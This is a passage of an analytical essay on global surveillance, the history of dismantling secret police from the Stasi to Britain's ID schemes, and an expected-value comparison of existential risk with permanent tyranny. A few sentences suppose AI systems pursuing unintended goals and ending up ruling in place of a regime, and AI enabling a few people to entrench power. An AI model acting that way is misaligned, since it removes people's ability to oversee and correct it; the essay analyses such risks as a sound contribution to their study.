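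Ubiquitous surveillance could partly solve the problem of rulers receiving false information. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain that people needed to survive. Cameras in the granaries would have shown the truth. But cameras would not reveal what people would say if they felt safe, and frightened engineers might train the software to report what the ruler wanted to hear. Many regimes have fallen because mistakes based on bad information led them to lose a foreign war, which could not happen to a global regime. It could still make domestic mistakes as bad as the Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions of people without removing the party from power. Poor information would therefore make a global regime more dangerous to its subjects, but perhaps would not make it collapse any sooner.

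Division among the leaders is a stronger reason to expect collapse. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse* (1991) compares the hardliners who defended communism in Beijing in 1989 with those who tried to defend it in Moscow two years later. Deng Xiaoping, China's leading reformer, sided with the hardliners and had just enough authority to overcome divisions in the army. Mikhail Gorbachev did not join the plotters in Moscow, and they failed. The article suggests that the Soviet system might have survived if he had joined them.

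The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in ChinaTalk's *Kotkin on China* that a communist party cannot open up politically and then stop halfway, because people keep pushing until they have gone beyond the party's monopoly on power. He recalls Leonid Brezhnev telling colleagues during the Prague Spring of 1968 that "reform is counterrevolution". On this view, one sincere reformer at the top could undo a global regime even if the public could not resist it. Surveillance would protect the regime from such a person only if somebody more orthodox controlled it. AI that faithfully followed the founders' instructions would protect the regime better, unless the founders had left their successors a way to change those instructions.

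Economic stagnation helped discredit Soviet communism, but North Korea's rulers survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. A global regime would have no rivals to fall behind, but it would still have to maintain its equipment. If each of Bostrom's neck-worn tags lasted five years, the world would need 1.6 billion new ones a year, more than the number of smartphones it now makes. If its factories declined, the regime could eventually lose its ability to watch people.

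The AI might also fail. Majority voting protects against random errors, but not against a flaw that every copy shares. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their main uncertainty about challengers is cybersecurity, since a single attack might do worldwide damage to a highly centralized system. Such a failure could free people, but if AI systems pursued goals that nobody had intended, they could end up ruling in place of the regime.

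Unforeseen technology has upset powerful institutions before. Printing, for example, helped Protestantism spread faster than the Catholic Church could suppress it. A global regime might ban research to prevent this, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that complete stagnation would make stability on Earth easier to achieve. But stagnation could also leave the regime exposed to natural catastrophes. They cite Ord's estimate of about one in 10,000 for existential risk from natural causes this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such catastrophe over a million years would be about 63 per cent. An AI-run system with its own power supply might survive a disaster that killed everybody it ruled.

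### Whether a constitution could replace outside checks

Supporters of a democratic world federation reply that internal checks can restrain a government that has no rival states. In the *Federalist Papers*, James Madison argued that one faction would be less likely to dominate a large republic than a small one, because a large republic would contain more groups and they would find it harder to unite. He also wanted the officials in each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the other branches. A world federation would be larger and more varied than any republic he considered.

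In 1948, a committee at the University of Chicago published a draft world constitution along these lines. It placed the armed forces under a separate Chamber of Guardians and created a Tribune of the People to defend minorities. The Econlib reader who defended planned world government went further, suggesting that a true federation would need no army, only police at several levels. A would-be despot would then have no single force to take over. A federation could also preserve some means of escape, since people could move between member countries and compare how each treated them.

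Past constitutions give some reason to doubt that a world federation would last. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 have typically lasted about 19 years. Courts and legislatures have also often relied on pressure from abroad, which a world federation would lack. The Cato Institute adds that world government would worsen voter ignorance, so the public might be slow to notice one branch taking over the others. But the record is of little use in comparing a planned federation with the alternatives. Another Econlib reader asked the federation's defender for data showing that a planned world government would be less likely to turn totalitarian than an unplanned one. There are no such data, because neither has ever existed.

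Ubiquitous surveillance would make the federation's task harder. Police at several levels can check one another only if they control their own information. If they all depended on the same global feed, whoever ran it could learn their plans, and a dissident who moved to another member country would still be wearing the same surveillance tag.

The technology that could preserve a tyranny might also preserve these checks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except changes its founders had endorsed, such as those made by democratic vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI "treaty bots" that could enforce an agreement even after both parties regretted it. AI that refused to serve anyone who cancelled an election would be a much stronger safeguard than a written promise. But its designers would have to specify what counts as an election,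 who can vote and when an emergency is real. If they got any of these wrong, the safeguard might stop later generations from correcting the mistake.

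## How surveillance states have been dismantled

The surveillance system itself might be the mistake that later generations most want to correct. If they could dismantle it, capture would be less permanent than the critics fear. Governments and crowds have at least partly dismantled several surveillance systems since 1945, but none of those systems watched everybody, and some returned under other names.

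An attempt to dismantle a surveillance state can be judged by whether it abolished the agency, repealed its powers, opened or destroyed its files, and removed its staff. Abolishing the agency may achieve little by itself. Tsar Alexander II abolished his secret police, the Third Section, in 1880, but a department of the interior ministry took over its work.

| System | Agency abolished | Powers repealed | Files opened or destroyed | Staff removed |
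|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany's Stasi, 1989–91 | Yes | Yes | Opened, except those already destroyed | Nearly all |
| Romania's Securitate, 1989 | Yes, but a successor followed within three months | In part | Opened slowly from 1999 | In part |
| The Soviet KGB, 1991 | Split up and renamed | Very little | Mostly still closed | Few |
| Taiwan's martial-law system, 1987–92 | One agency went, another stayed | In stages | Opened over nearly four decades | No general removal |
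| Brazil's SNI, 1990 | Yes, but a civilian office took over | In part | Opened gradually | 144 officers at the start |
| US domestic intelligence, 1975–78 | No | Narrowed | Published in part | Few |
| Swiss federal police files, 1989–93 | No | Narrowed | Opened to the people in them | Few |
| Britain's wartime identity cards, 1952 | No | Yes | Kept for the health service | Not attempted |
| Britain's identity register, 2010–11 | No, it still issued passports | Yes | Destroyed | Not attempted |

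Only East Germany did well on all four tests.

### Citizens in the Stasi's offices

By November 1989, East Germans' flight through Hungary and marches in Leipzig had badly weakened their government. It renamed the Stasi the Office for National Security but at first had no plans to dissolve it, according to The Berlin Wall's *Dissolving the Stasi*. Meanwhile, officers began secretly removing and destroying files.

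On 4 December 1989, members of Leipzig's new democratic groups negotiated with senior Stasi officers. That evening, about 30 citizens peacefully occupied the Stasi's Leipzig building and stopped the destruction of documents (Runde Ecke, *December 4, 1989*). Citizens in Erfurt and Rostock occupied Stasi offices the same day, but the Berlin headquarters kept operating (German History in Documents and Images). The citizens' committees overseeing the dissolution warned that the headquarters could rebuild the service because it had its own structures throughout the country (Chronik der Wende, *The Fall of the Wall*).

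On 15 January 1990, several thousand people forced their way into the Stasi headquarters. The officers on duty did not resist. The crowd wanted the government to dissolve the Stasi completely, but it also wanted to save the files as evidence of what the Stasi had done.

Because the Stasi's files were saved, employers could identify and dismiss its former staff and informants. The Stasi Records Archive still answers requests from public bodies about people in public service. But the removal was incomplete, and when a new director took over the archive in 2011, nearly fifty former Stasi employees were working there.

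The Stasi's files were full of its victims' secrets, so keeping them was risky. In February 1990, East Germany's Round Table, where the government negotiated with the opposition, agreed to destroy the Stasi's magnetic tapes, partly because anyone who obtained them could have searched them quickly. It left most of the paper files alone. This compromise would be much harder with a digital system, because the searchable archive might be the only one.

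A parliamentary committee then helped write rules for the paper files. It included 16 representatives of the citizens' committees alongside 11 deputies, according to BStU's documentary history *Vernichten oder Offenlegen* ("Destroy or Disclose"). West German law kept personal data secret for thirty years, which would have stopped most victims from reading their files. The Stasi Records Act of 1991 gave everyone the right to ask for their own file. It got around the secrecy rule by having information about other people redacted, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi*.

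Unlike the other countries in the table, East Germany also united with a state that already had police, judges and intelligence services, so the united country could manage without the Stasi's staff. But the loss of trust in heavily watched counties outlasted the Stasi.

### Romania and Russia

Romania had the more violent revolution but kept more of its secret police. The new rulers disbanded the Securitate on 30 December 1989, eight days after Ceaușescu fled, and set up the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI) on 26 March 1990.

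Nobody outside SRI could easily check how many of its officers came from the Securitate. In September 1993 its director, Virgil Măgureanu, said they made up 60 per cent of his staff, but four months later he said 17 or 18 per cent. In March 1994 he claimed that the new service had offered jobs to only a third of the Securitate's roughly 15,000 officers, or about 5,000 people. The Federation of American Scientists reports an estimate of about 50,000 officers and finds it hard to believe that the new services did not inherit the old one's methods.

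SRI also inherited most of the files. Romanians gained a legal right to see their own files in 1999, but SRI kept most of the archive for several more years. In 2006 President Traian Băsescu announced that all officers from the Securitate's domestic intelligence division had left the service, but said this information was "yet to be checked", according to HotNews' *Romanian President*. By then Romania was in NATO and about to join the European Union. *Intelligence sector reform in Romania* (2022) argues that cooperation with Western agencies helped make the Romanian services more democratic, within limits.

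Russia had an even better opportunity to dismantle its surveillance state. In August 1991 the KGB's chairman helped lead a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev that collapsed in three days. A crowd outside the KGB's headquarters in Moscow pulled down the statue of its founder but did not go in. The KGB hurriedly made some changes of its own, which a spokesman later said were meant "to soothe popular unrest" and protect its staff, buildings and archives, according to *When Will Democrats Control*.

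That October, Gorbachev and the State Council ordered the KGB dismantled, and its duties went to separate agencies. But its equipment, facilities and personnel stayed intact, according to PONARS Eurasia. Its domestic successor ignored President Boris Yeltsin's request to move KGB files to more accessible archives, according to an E-International Relations essay. Azrael and Rahr (1993) warned in *The Formation and Development of the Russian KGB, 1991-1994* that the agency was under no effective social, legal or political control and might obstruct further reform.

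In 2003 Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, issued a decree strengthening the FSB, the KGB's main successor. Bacon and Renz (2003), in *Restructuring Security in Russia*, call this the most dramatic reorganization of the security forces since Yeltsin's time. The FSB took over the border guards and part of the communications agency, which reunited some of the parts of the KGB that reformers had separated about twelve years earlier.

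East Germany lost its secret police and the Soviet Union did not, probably because East German citizens reached the files while the Stasi was still weak, and West Germany could supply replacements. In Moscow, the KGB's own people stayed in charge of the buildings. The fall of the regime does not explain the difference, since both states disappeared.

### Taiwan and Brazil

In Taiwan, the party that imposed martial law in 1949 also lifted it, in July 1987. President Chiang Ching-kuo had told the publisher of the *Washington Post* of his plan in October 1986. The Lowy Institute attributes the decision to three decades of rapid economic growth, Taiwan's loss of international status, and a revival of political activism. Activists had illegally founded an opposition party in 1986, and Chiang chose not to arrest them.

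Taiwan's government gave up its powers more slowly. A new security law immediately restored many of them, and the emergency provisions that overrode the constitution stayed in force until 1991. Thousands of students who gathered in Taipei in March 1990 made abolishing those provisions one of their main demands, according to Taipei Times' *April 26 to May 2* (2021). In 1992 the government turned the Garrison Command, which had detained, tortured and murdered dissidents, into a coast guard and reserve command.

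The National Security Bureau, which had also spied on dissidents, survived. In February 2026, more than 38 years after martial law ended, it announced that it had declassified all its political files from the martial-law period and given them to the National Archives, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Taipei Times (2020) reported that files released earlier by other bodies contain evidence of abuses up to 2000, when the governing party first lost the presidency. The files also describe how officials watched suspects' whole families, even after executing or imprisoning the suspects.

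Brazil's National Information Service, or SNI, spied on more than 300,000 people during the dictatorship that began in 1964. The generals gave up the presidency in 1985, but the SNI managed to keep spying for another five years, according to Global Voices' *In Brazil, the intelligence services spied on over 300,000 citizens* (2024). In 1990 Fernando Collor, the first president chosen by popular vote since the coup, replaced the agency with a civilian-led secretariat and dismissed 144 SNI officers.

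Brazil abolished its dictatorship's intelligence agency, and in 1999 Congress established a successor, ABIN. Cepik (2021) writes that the intelligence system around ABIN later grew to 42 leading agencies, while legislative oversight developed slowly and concentrated on ABIN itself. Brazil's police have since accused ABIN officials of illegally using phone-location software to follow opponents of President Jair Bolsonaro. Abolishing the dictatorship's agency did not remove the risk that a later government would misuse its successor.

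### The United States, Switzerland and Britain

Elected governments have cut back surveillance without falling. In the United States, much of the pressure came from leaks. In March 1971, burglars opposed to the Vietnam War stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed copies to newspapers. More press investigations followed, and in 1975 the Senate set up the Church Committee to examine the intelligence agencies. It held 21 public and 250 closed hearings.

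Both houses of Congress then created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 they passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (Levin Center, *Frank Church and the Church Committee*, 2021). The Supreme Court had already ruled in 1972 that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups for national security reasons. The 1978 act added a special court to approve wiretaps of suspected foreign agents in the United States.

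The FBI continued to operate but watched fewer people. The attorney general issued new guidelines in April 1976, and by 1977 the number of groups and individuals under domestic investigation had fallen substantially, according to GAO's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Conduct of Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1977). The FBI lost little by giving up these investigations. GAO's *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1977) found that only 10 of 319 sample cases had provided advance warning of violence, helped solve a related crime or led investigators to items apparently meant for criminal use.

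Swiss politicians discovered the federal police's files almost by accident. The justice minister, Elisabeth Kopp, resigned after admitting that she had warned her husband about an investigation, and a parliamentary commission investigated her department. In November 1989 it revealed that the federal police had an index of about 900,000 cards in a country of about 6.5 million people, though some cards concerned foreigners, organizations or events. Three months later investigators learned of more files, according to the Swiss parliamentary commission of inquiry (1990).

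In March 1990, 35,000 people demonstrated in Bern for the abolition of the Swiss secret police, according to Swissinfo's *Snooping scandal leads to police shake-up*. The authorities instead gave people access to their files. About 350,000 people asked to see theirs, and about 40,000 of them had one, according to Statewatch's *Swiss get access to police files*. Meanwhile, the police had created about 30,000 new files. In 1998, three-quarters of voters rejected a proposal to abolish the political police.

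Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the register of cardholders. That December a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman who stopped him. He lost in court, but the judges criticized the police for routinely using a wartime law in peacetime. The Conservatives won the 1951 election and ended the cards in February 1952. They kept the register, which the National Health Service continued to use to track patients.

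The UK's later identity card scheme was dismantled more thoroughly. The coalition that took office in 2010 used its first bill to abolish the cards. It wiped and shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes, according to the Home Office's *ID card database destroyed*. The UK government's *Cancellation of the ID card scheme* put the cost at £375,000 for decommissioning the system and destroying the data, and £2.253 million for ending or changing the contracts. But the disks and tapes held details of only 15,000 people, about one in 4,000 residents. Hardly anyone depended on the database, so it was much easier to close than one that a whole country uses every day.

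### Whether the regime had to fall

In these cases, democracies curbed surveillance without collapsing. Journalists, leakers and legislators exposed the surveillance, courts limited it, and voters sometimes elected a party that had promised to end it. Congress likewise stopped the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, after Snowden's leak.

In the autocracies, surveillance was dismantled when the regime ended, as in East Germany, or liberalized itself, as in Taiwan. Brazil's SNI outlived military rule by five years, which suggests that the end of a dictatorship may only create the opportunity for dismantling. None of these regimes gave up its surveillance while otherwise ruling as before. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to recover from the capture of a global surveillance system, because a captured system would belong to an autocracy, whatever kind of government had built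 it.

Nine cases from eight countries are too few to estimate how often dismantling succeeds. They are also all well-known attempts, and they leave out surveillance systems still running in dictatorships, such as North Korea's. The cases also don't show that a free press or a rival party is enough to make dismantling last. Russia had both in the early 1990s, and its secret police still recovered.

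### How long the changes lasted

The American reforms began to loosen within seven years. The attorney general's guidelines of 1976 were not a statute, so later attorneys general could rewrite them. William French Smith replaced them with looser ones in 1983, and in 2002 John Ashcroft allowed agents looking for terrorists to attend public meetings without suspecting anyone of a crime. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance* traces these revisions. From October 2001, the NSA collected some Americans' communications without the court orders that the 1978 act required. Congress had passed that act to restrain wiretapping, but in 2008 it added Section 702, which became the legal basis for a much larger programme.

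Section 702 also shows that a repealed power may not disappear at once, since collection continued after the law lapsed in June 2026. In November the intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. President Trump had tied his support for renewal to an elections bill, IBTimes UK reported, so the law's future depended partly on a dispute that had little to do with surveillance.

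About twenty years after the Swiss scandal, a parliamentary watchdog found that the reorganized service had collected data on roughly 200,000 people and had not followed legal procedures for most of its files. The public outcry was much smaller this time, according to Swissinfo's *Secret service files prompt muted reaction*. Surveillance had grown back partly because voters wanted it to, and in 2016 about two-thirds of Swiss voters approved new powers to tap phones and hack computers.

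Britain brought identity cards back with a 2006 law, more than fifty years after wartime cards ended. Prime Minister Keir Starmer then announced a digital identity scheme in September 2025, less than fifteen years after the shredding. A change of leader within the same party was enough to end it. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, dropped the scheme in July 2026. Almost 3 million people had signed a petition against it, and it would have cost an estimated £1.8 billion over three years, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026).

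Even then, the government went ahead with a voluntary system of digital wallets and credentials, according to Biometric Update's *UK rules out joining EU Digital Identity Wallet*. Voluntary credentials are much less intrusive than a compulsory national card and may never become one. But a later government that wanted a compulsory scheme would have less left to build.

People who want to limit surveillance have to reverse each new expansion of it. Suppose a new expansion came every 25 years and a country had a 95 per cent chance of reversing each one. Within 350 years, it would more likely than not have failed to reverse at least one. In a world of separate countries, one such failure would still leave other countries free.

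### What would remain under a global system

A world government would have no foreign help or pressure to dismantle its secret police. In past cases, West Germany took over from the East German state, NATO and the European Union gave Romania a reason to reform, and Taiwan's government worried about its standing abroad. A world government would also have to find replacements for its secret police among people who had grown up under its rule.

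Future surveillance states might also have no guards who could refuse to shoot. The Stasi officers who let the crowd in had spent months watching their government lose control of the streets, and they may have wondered who would rule them next. Such doubts would not affect automated weapons or locked data centres. Citizens might not be able to secure the archive by occupying a building, since operators could copy it to another continent in minutes.

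A free press and rival parties could survive as long as honest people ran the global system. A global electorate could then vote to shrink the system, and a global court could narrow its powers. Tags that lasted five years would make this easier, because the government could end most of the monitoring by not replacing them. But these remedies would have to work before anyone captured the system, because whoever captured it could watch reporters meet their sources and could arrest opposition candidates.

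A surveillance system that prevented catastrophes would be hard to dismantle even if no tyrant controlled it. The FBI could give up its domestic investigations partly because so few had produced anything useful. A global agency might claim to have intercepted thousands of attacks, and some of those claims might be true. If an easily made weapon still existed and nobody had found another defence against it, even people who hated the surveillance would have good reason to keep it.

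## Comparing two irreversible losses

If a working surveillance system would be that hard to remove, people would have to decide before building it whether its protection was worth the risk of permanent tyranny. Several writers have put numbers on one danger or the other, but they measured different things over different periods.

### What the published estimates measure

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan gave the best-known estimate of the risk of tyranny, a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours reprints his conditional estimates, which are 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall during the next thousand years and 25 per cent if it falls to one. Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality traits would change his estimate less, to 3 per cent if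 parents stayed free to choose and 10 per cent if governments regulated it extensively.

Stephen Clare, who wrote the later edition of the 80,000 Hours profile, made a rough calculation for about the next century:

1. There is a 25 per cent chance that new technology, particularly AI, will make it technically possible to entrench a regime indefinitely.
2. If so, there is a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group will try.
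3. If somebody tries, there is a 5 per cent chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The product is about 0.3 per cent, or roughly 1 in 330. Elsewhere the profile says only that the risk is "below 1%", which is also true of Clare's original estimate of about 1 in 30,000 (10 per cent × 3 per cent × 1 per cent). 80,000 Hours says it updated the article in response to feedback, and the estimate is now about a hundred times higher. The middle step changed most. It now requires only that somebody tries to use the technology, rather than that a totalitarian state gets it first or that the first state to get it becomes totalitarian.

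David Althaus was one of the readers who thought 1 in 30,000 was too low. Clare expected most other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower, but Althaus replied that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. He guessed that autocracies account for 20 to 25 per cent of world GDP, and a naive extrapolation would give them a similar share of the future. He also feared that fanatics with advanced AI would rather change the world to fit their beliefs than give those beliefs up. He therefore thought there might be more than a 1 per cent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a significant part of humanity's future. But he agreed with Clare that no such regime was likely to control most of it, so their views are closer than their estimates are.

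80,000 Hours now worries more about a broader danger, the possibility that AI will let a few people, totalitarian or not, make all the important decisions. Rose Hadshar's 2025 profile for the organization, *Extreme power concentration*, ranks this among the world's most pressing problems but does not give a probability that could replace Clare's.

On the other side of the comparison, Ord's *The Precipice* puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human goals, and 1 in 6 in total. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeated the figures for individual risks but declined to update them, because he had rounded them heavily and none had moved far. He thought the news on pandemics was mixed. Several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year, when vaccines had typically taken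 a decade or more to develop. But governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models might increase the number of people able to make a biological weapon. In a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the total at roughly 1 in 6.

The essay series *Exaggerating the risks* argues that several leading estimates, including Ord's for biological risks, are too high. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, are also less worried than experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 per cent. For extinction from an engineered pathogen, the figures were 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates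 barely moved closer together.

In 2025 the institute asked experts about a much smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They put the yearly chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. They thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would lower it to about 0.4 per cent. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization is 12,000 times as many deaths, so these estimates are weak evidence about extinction. But they suggest that experts expect a lot from monitoring laboratories and suppliers instead of everybody.

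### Why nobody can simply subtract them

Caplan's 5 per cent covers a thousand years, ten times as long as Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Spread evenly, Caplan's figure is about 0.5 per cent per century, close to Clare's 0.3 per cent and well below Ord's 3.3 per cent. The early edition of the 80,000 Hours profile treats Caplan's figure as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism and says the true risk is much lower, since most long-lasting regimes would eventually end. Caplan might well agree, because his definition requires a regime to last only a thousand years.

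Ord's total of one in six also includes the chance of an unrecoverable dystopia, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Comparing the whole total with the risk of tyranny would therefore count some tyranny on both sides.

The two estimates may rest on different assumptions about the future. If a one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of surviving the thousand years in which Caplan's regime might emerge. Ord does not expect the risk to stay that high, but Caplan, who worries far less about such risks, presumably assumed much better odds of survival. Tyranny could also change the risk of extinction. Caplan suggests in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously.

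The biggest problem with these figures is that none of them measures how much surveillance would change each risk, which is what a decision about it depends on. Caplan's conditional estimates come closest, because they show how much more he fears a united world than a divided one. But a world government could exist without making people wear cameras. The estimates also don't show that unification causes tyranny, since a tyrant might unite the world by conquering it.

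### A break-even test

A simple model can show what someone would have to believe for the system to be worth building. It needs five quantities:

- *h* is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe of the kind that surveillance could prevent.
- *e* is the share of those catastrophes that the system would prevent.
- *c* is the amount by which the system raises the yearly chance of capture.
- *q* is the share of captures that become permanent, in the sense that they destroy almost all chance of a good future.
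- *b* is how bad permanent tyranny is compared with extinction. If they are equally bad, *b* is 1.

The system prevents a loss of *e* × *h* each year and adds a loss of *c* × *q* × *b*. It lowers the expected loss when

*e* × *h* > *c* × *q* × *b*

Suppose *h* is 0.1 per cent, the system prevents half of these catastrophes, and tyranny is as bad as extinction. The left side is then 0.05 per cent. If every capture is permanent, the system is worth having only if *c* is below 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000 a year. If only a fifth of captures become permanent, the threshold rises to 0.25 per cent. If the yearly chance of capture is 1 in 1,000, the system is worth having only if fewer than half of captures become permanent.

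Preventing half of the catastrophes would be difficult. If there were 8,000 plotters and one successful attack were enough to cause a catastrophe, the system could miss no more than about 9 in every 100,000 plotters.

The value of *h* is also disputable, because 0.1 per cent a year adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century, about three times Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. The table keeps *e* at one half and shows the highest yearly value of *c* × *q* × *b* at which the system would break even. The estimates for pathogens include accidents and attacks by governments, which public surveillance might not stop, so using them favours the system.

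| Basis for *h* | Break-even if the danger lasts as long as the system | Break-even if the danger lasts 50 years and the system 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The illustrative 0.1% a year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Ord on engineered pandemics | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Median expert on engineered pathogens, 2022 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 310,000 |
| Median superforecaster on engineered pathogens, 2022 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 31 million |

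The last column covers the case in which people find a good defence after 50 years but cannot get rid of the surveillance. The system prevents losses of 0.05 per cent a year for 50 years, or 2.5 per cent in total, but somebody might capture it at any time in a thousand years. The break-even risk of capture is therefore 0.0025 per cent a year, a twentieth of the earlier figure. A government that could reliably dismantle the system once the danger had passed could accept twenty times that yearly risk.

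Caplan's figures can support either conclusion. His 25 per cent estimate for a world with one government equals about 0.03 per cent a year. If that were the risk of permanent capture and *b* were 1, the system would pass the test in the first row for as long as the danger lasted. But if the danger ended after 50 years and the system stayed, the risk would be more than ten times too high to pass.

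The danger might never end, though. A constant *h* of 0.1 per cent a year gives humanity a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a thousand years, and a system that halved *h* would reduce that to 39 per cent. The danger could also rise suddenly, perhaps to 10 per cent a year if somebody published instructions for an easily made doomsday weapon. The break-even point would then rise to 5 per cent a year. Somebody would almost certainly capture a system just below that point within a century, but it would still pass the test because extinction would otherwise probably come first.

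### When the system might make tyranny less likely

The model assumes that *c* is positive, but *c* has to be measured against what would happen without the system. If Bostrom is right that a careful project could pre-empt a cruder one, *c* could be negative.

In an earlier example with a 50 per cent chance of a crisis, the careful project cut the risk of lasting tyranny from 15 per cent to 7.5 per cent over 50 years, or by 0.15 percentage points a year. The right side of the inequality is then below zero, so the system would be worth having even if it never stopped an attack. In the version where a panicked government removed the safeguards, the project raised the risk from 6 per cent to 8 per cent, or by 0.04 points a year. The system would then narrowly pass in the first row of the table if the danger lasted.

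The other side of the inequality can also be negative. If a global state suppressed the research that people needed to defend themselves, as Tabarrok fears, *e* would fall below zero, and the system would increase both risks.

### Whether permanent tyranny is worse than extinction

Extinction is permanent and a tyranny might not be, which is a good reason to risk tyranny rather than extinction. But a tyranny that did last might be worse than extinction, because people would be alive to suffer under it. 80,000 Hours says that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse, and Caplan has raised the same possibility. Bostrom writes that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it "could be game over for political progress", since the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

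The value of *b* depends on what life under the regime would be like. On a scale where a free future is worth 100 and extinction 0, a future under a docile tyranny like Huxley's might be worth 10 if its subjects' lives were somewhat better than no life at all. Losing a free future to that tyranny would be a loss of 90 points, so *b* would be 0.9. If the subjects' misery made the future worth minus 100, the loss would be 200 points and *b* would be 2. If the yearly chance of capture is one in a thousand and a fifth of captures become permanent, the system in the first row fails the test once *b* exceeds 2.5.

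Althaus gives a reason to consider much higher values. Most tyrants treat suffering as a means to an end, but sadists may enjoy it, and fanatics may think their enemies deserve it. In his pilot survey, 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Answering a survey question is very different from building a hell, but a ruler with permanent control and advanced technology would need few people to agree with him.

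The comparison also depends on population ethics. Some philosophers think it is bad to create miserable lives but no loss if happy people never come to exist. On that view, extinction is bad mainly for the eight billion people who would die. If the 100 trillion future people in Huemer's calculation lived miserably under a tyranny instead, they would outnumber those eight billion by 12,500 to one, and *b* could be enormous. People who want to avoid this conclusion can also count the loss of happy future lives, which makes extinction far worse, but they must then count the future people who would live under tyranny too.

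The chance that a tyranny will end is also easy to count twice. It should lower *q* but not *b*, because *b* describes only tyrannies that never give way to a good future.

### The value of waiting to learn more

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined the choice between preserving wild land and developing it. Development is irreversible, but preserved land can still be developed later. They showed that people who expect to learn more about the benefits should be more reluctant to develop now than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping the choice open.

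Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a dangerous technology is coming, and people will find out in ten years whether it is. Building a permanent surveillance system gains 10 points if the danger is real and loses 8 if it isn't. Building it now is therefore worth 1 point on average, which is better than never building it. Waiting is worth 4 points on average, even if the delay reduces the gain from 10 points to 8, because people can then build the system only if the danger is real.

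This favours waiting only if people survive long enough to learn the answer, because extinction eliminates every option. If the delay subtracted 9 points, because the weapon would probably arrive before the system was ready, waiting would be worth half a point and people should build the system at once. Arrow and Fisher's landowner faces no such problem, because leaving a forest standing while he decides doesn't usually endanger him.

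Being able to dismantle the system has option value too. If people could build it now and remove it after ten years with a loss of 1 point, building would be worth 4.5 points on average, slightly more than waiting. Option value can therefore support either the critics or the defenders of surveillance, depending on which mistake would be easier to correct.

### Precaution on both sides

People who distrust probabilities might prefer to rely on the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The same reasoning could support building surveillance against doomsday weapons before governments are sure they need it, but also taking precautions against a ruler capturing the system before anyone is sure that would happen,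 since permanent tyranny is serious and irreversible too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to strong versions of the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that they forbid every course of action, including doing nothing.

A stricter rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. It gives no guidance here because building the system and refusing it could each lead to tyranny or extinction, so the worst outcome is the same for both. The system might miss an attacker, and a society that refused it might fall under a tyrant after a disaster. If building could lead only to tyranny and refusing only to extinction, the choice under maximin would depend only on whether *b* was above or below 1. Raising *b* from 0.99 to 1.01 would change that choice from building to refusing, even if one outcome were a million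 times more likely than the other.

Precaution is more useful for choosing between versions of the same policy. A system that deletes its recordings, or that expires unless several governments renew it, has a lower *c* or *q* than one that doesn't, and a designer can see that without knowing either number. The choice is harder when a safeguard also makes the system less likely to stop an attack.

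### Whether invented probabilities decide the result

People can choose the numbers in this arithmetic to suit the conclusion they want. If *h* is ten times too high and *c* is ten times too low, the comparison is wrong by a factor of a hundred, which is enough to reverse most of the results above. Errors that large are plausible. Clare's estimate rose about a hundredfold after feedback, and the experts and superforecasters of 2022 differed by a factor of a hundred on engineered pathogens. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes that Ord warned readers not to take his numbers as precise or completely objective, and that he wanted only to show the right order of magnitude. A decision about surveillance may need more accurate estimates.

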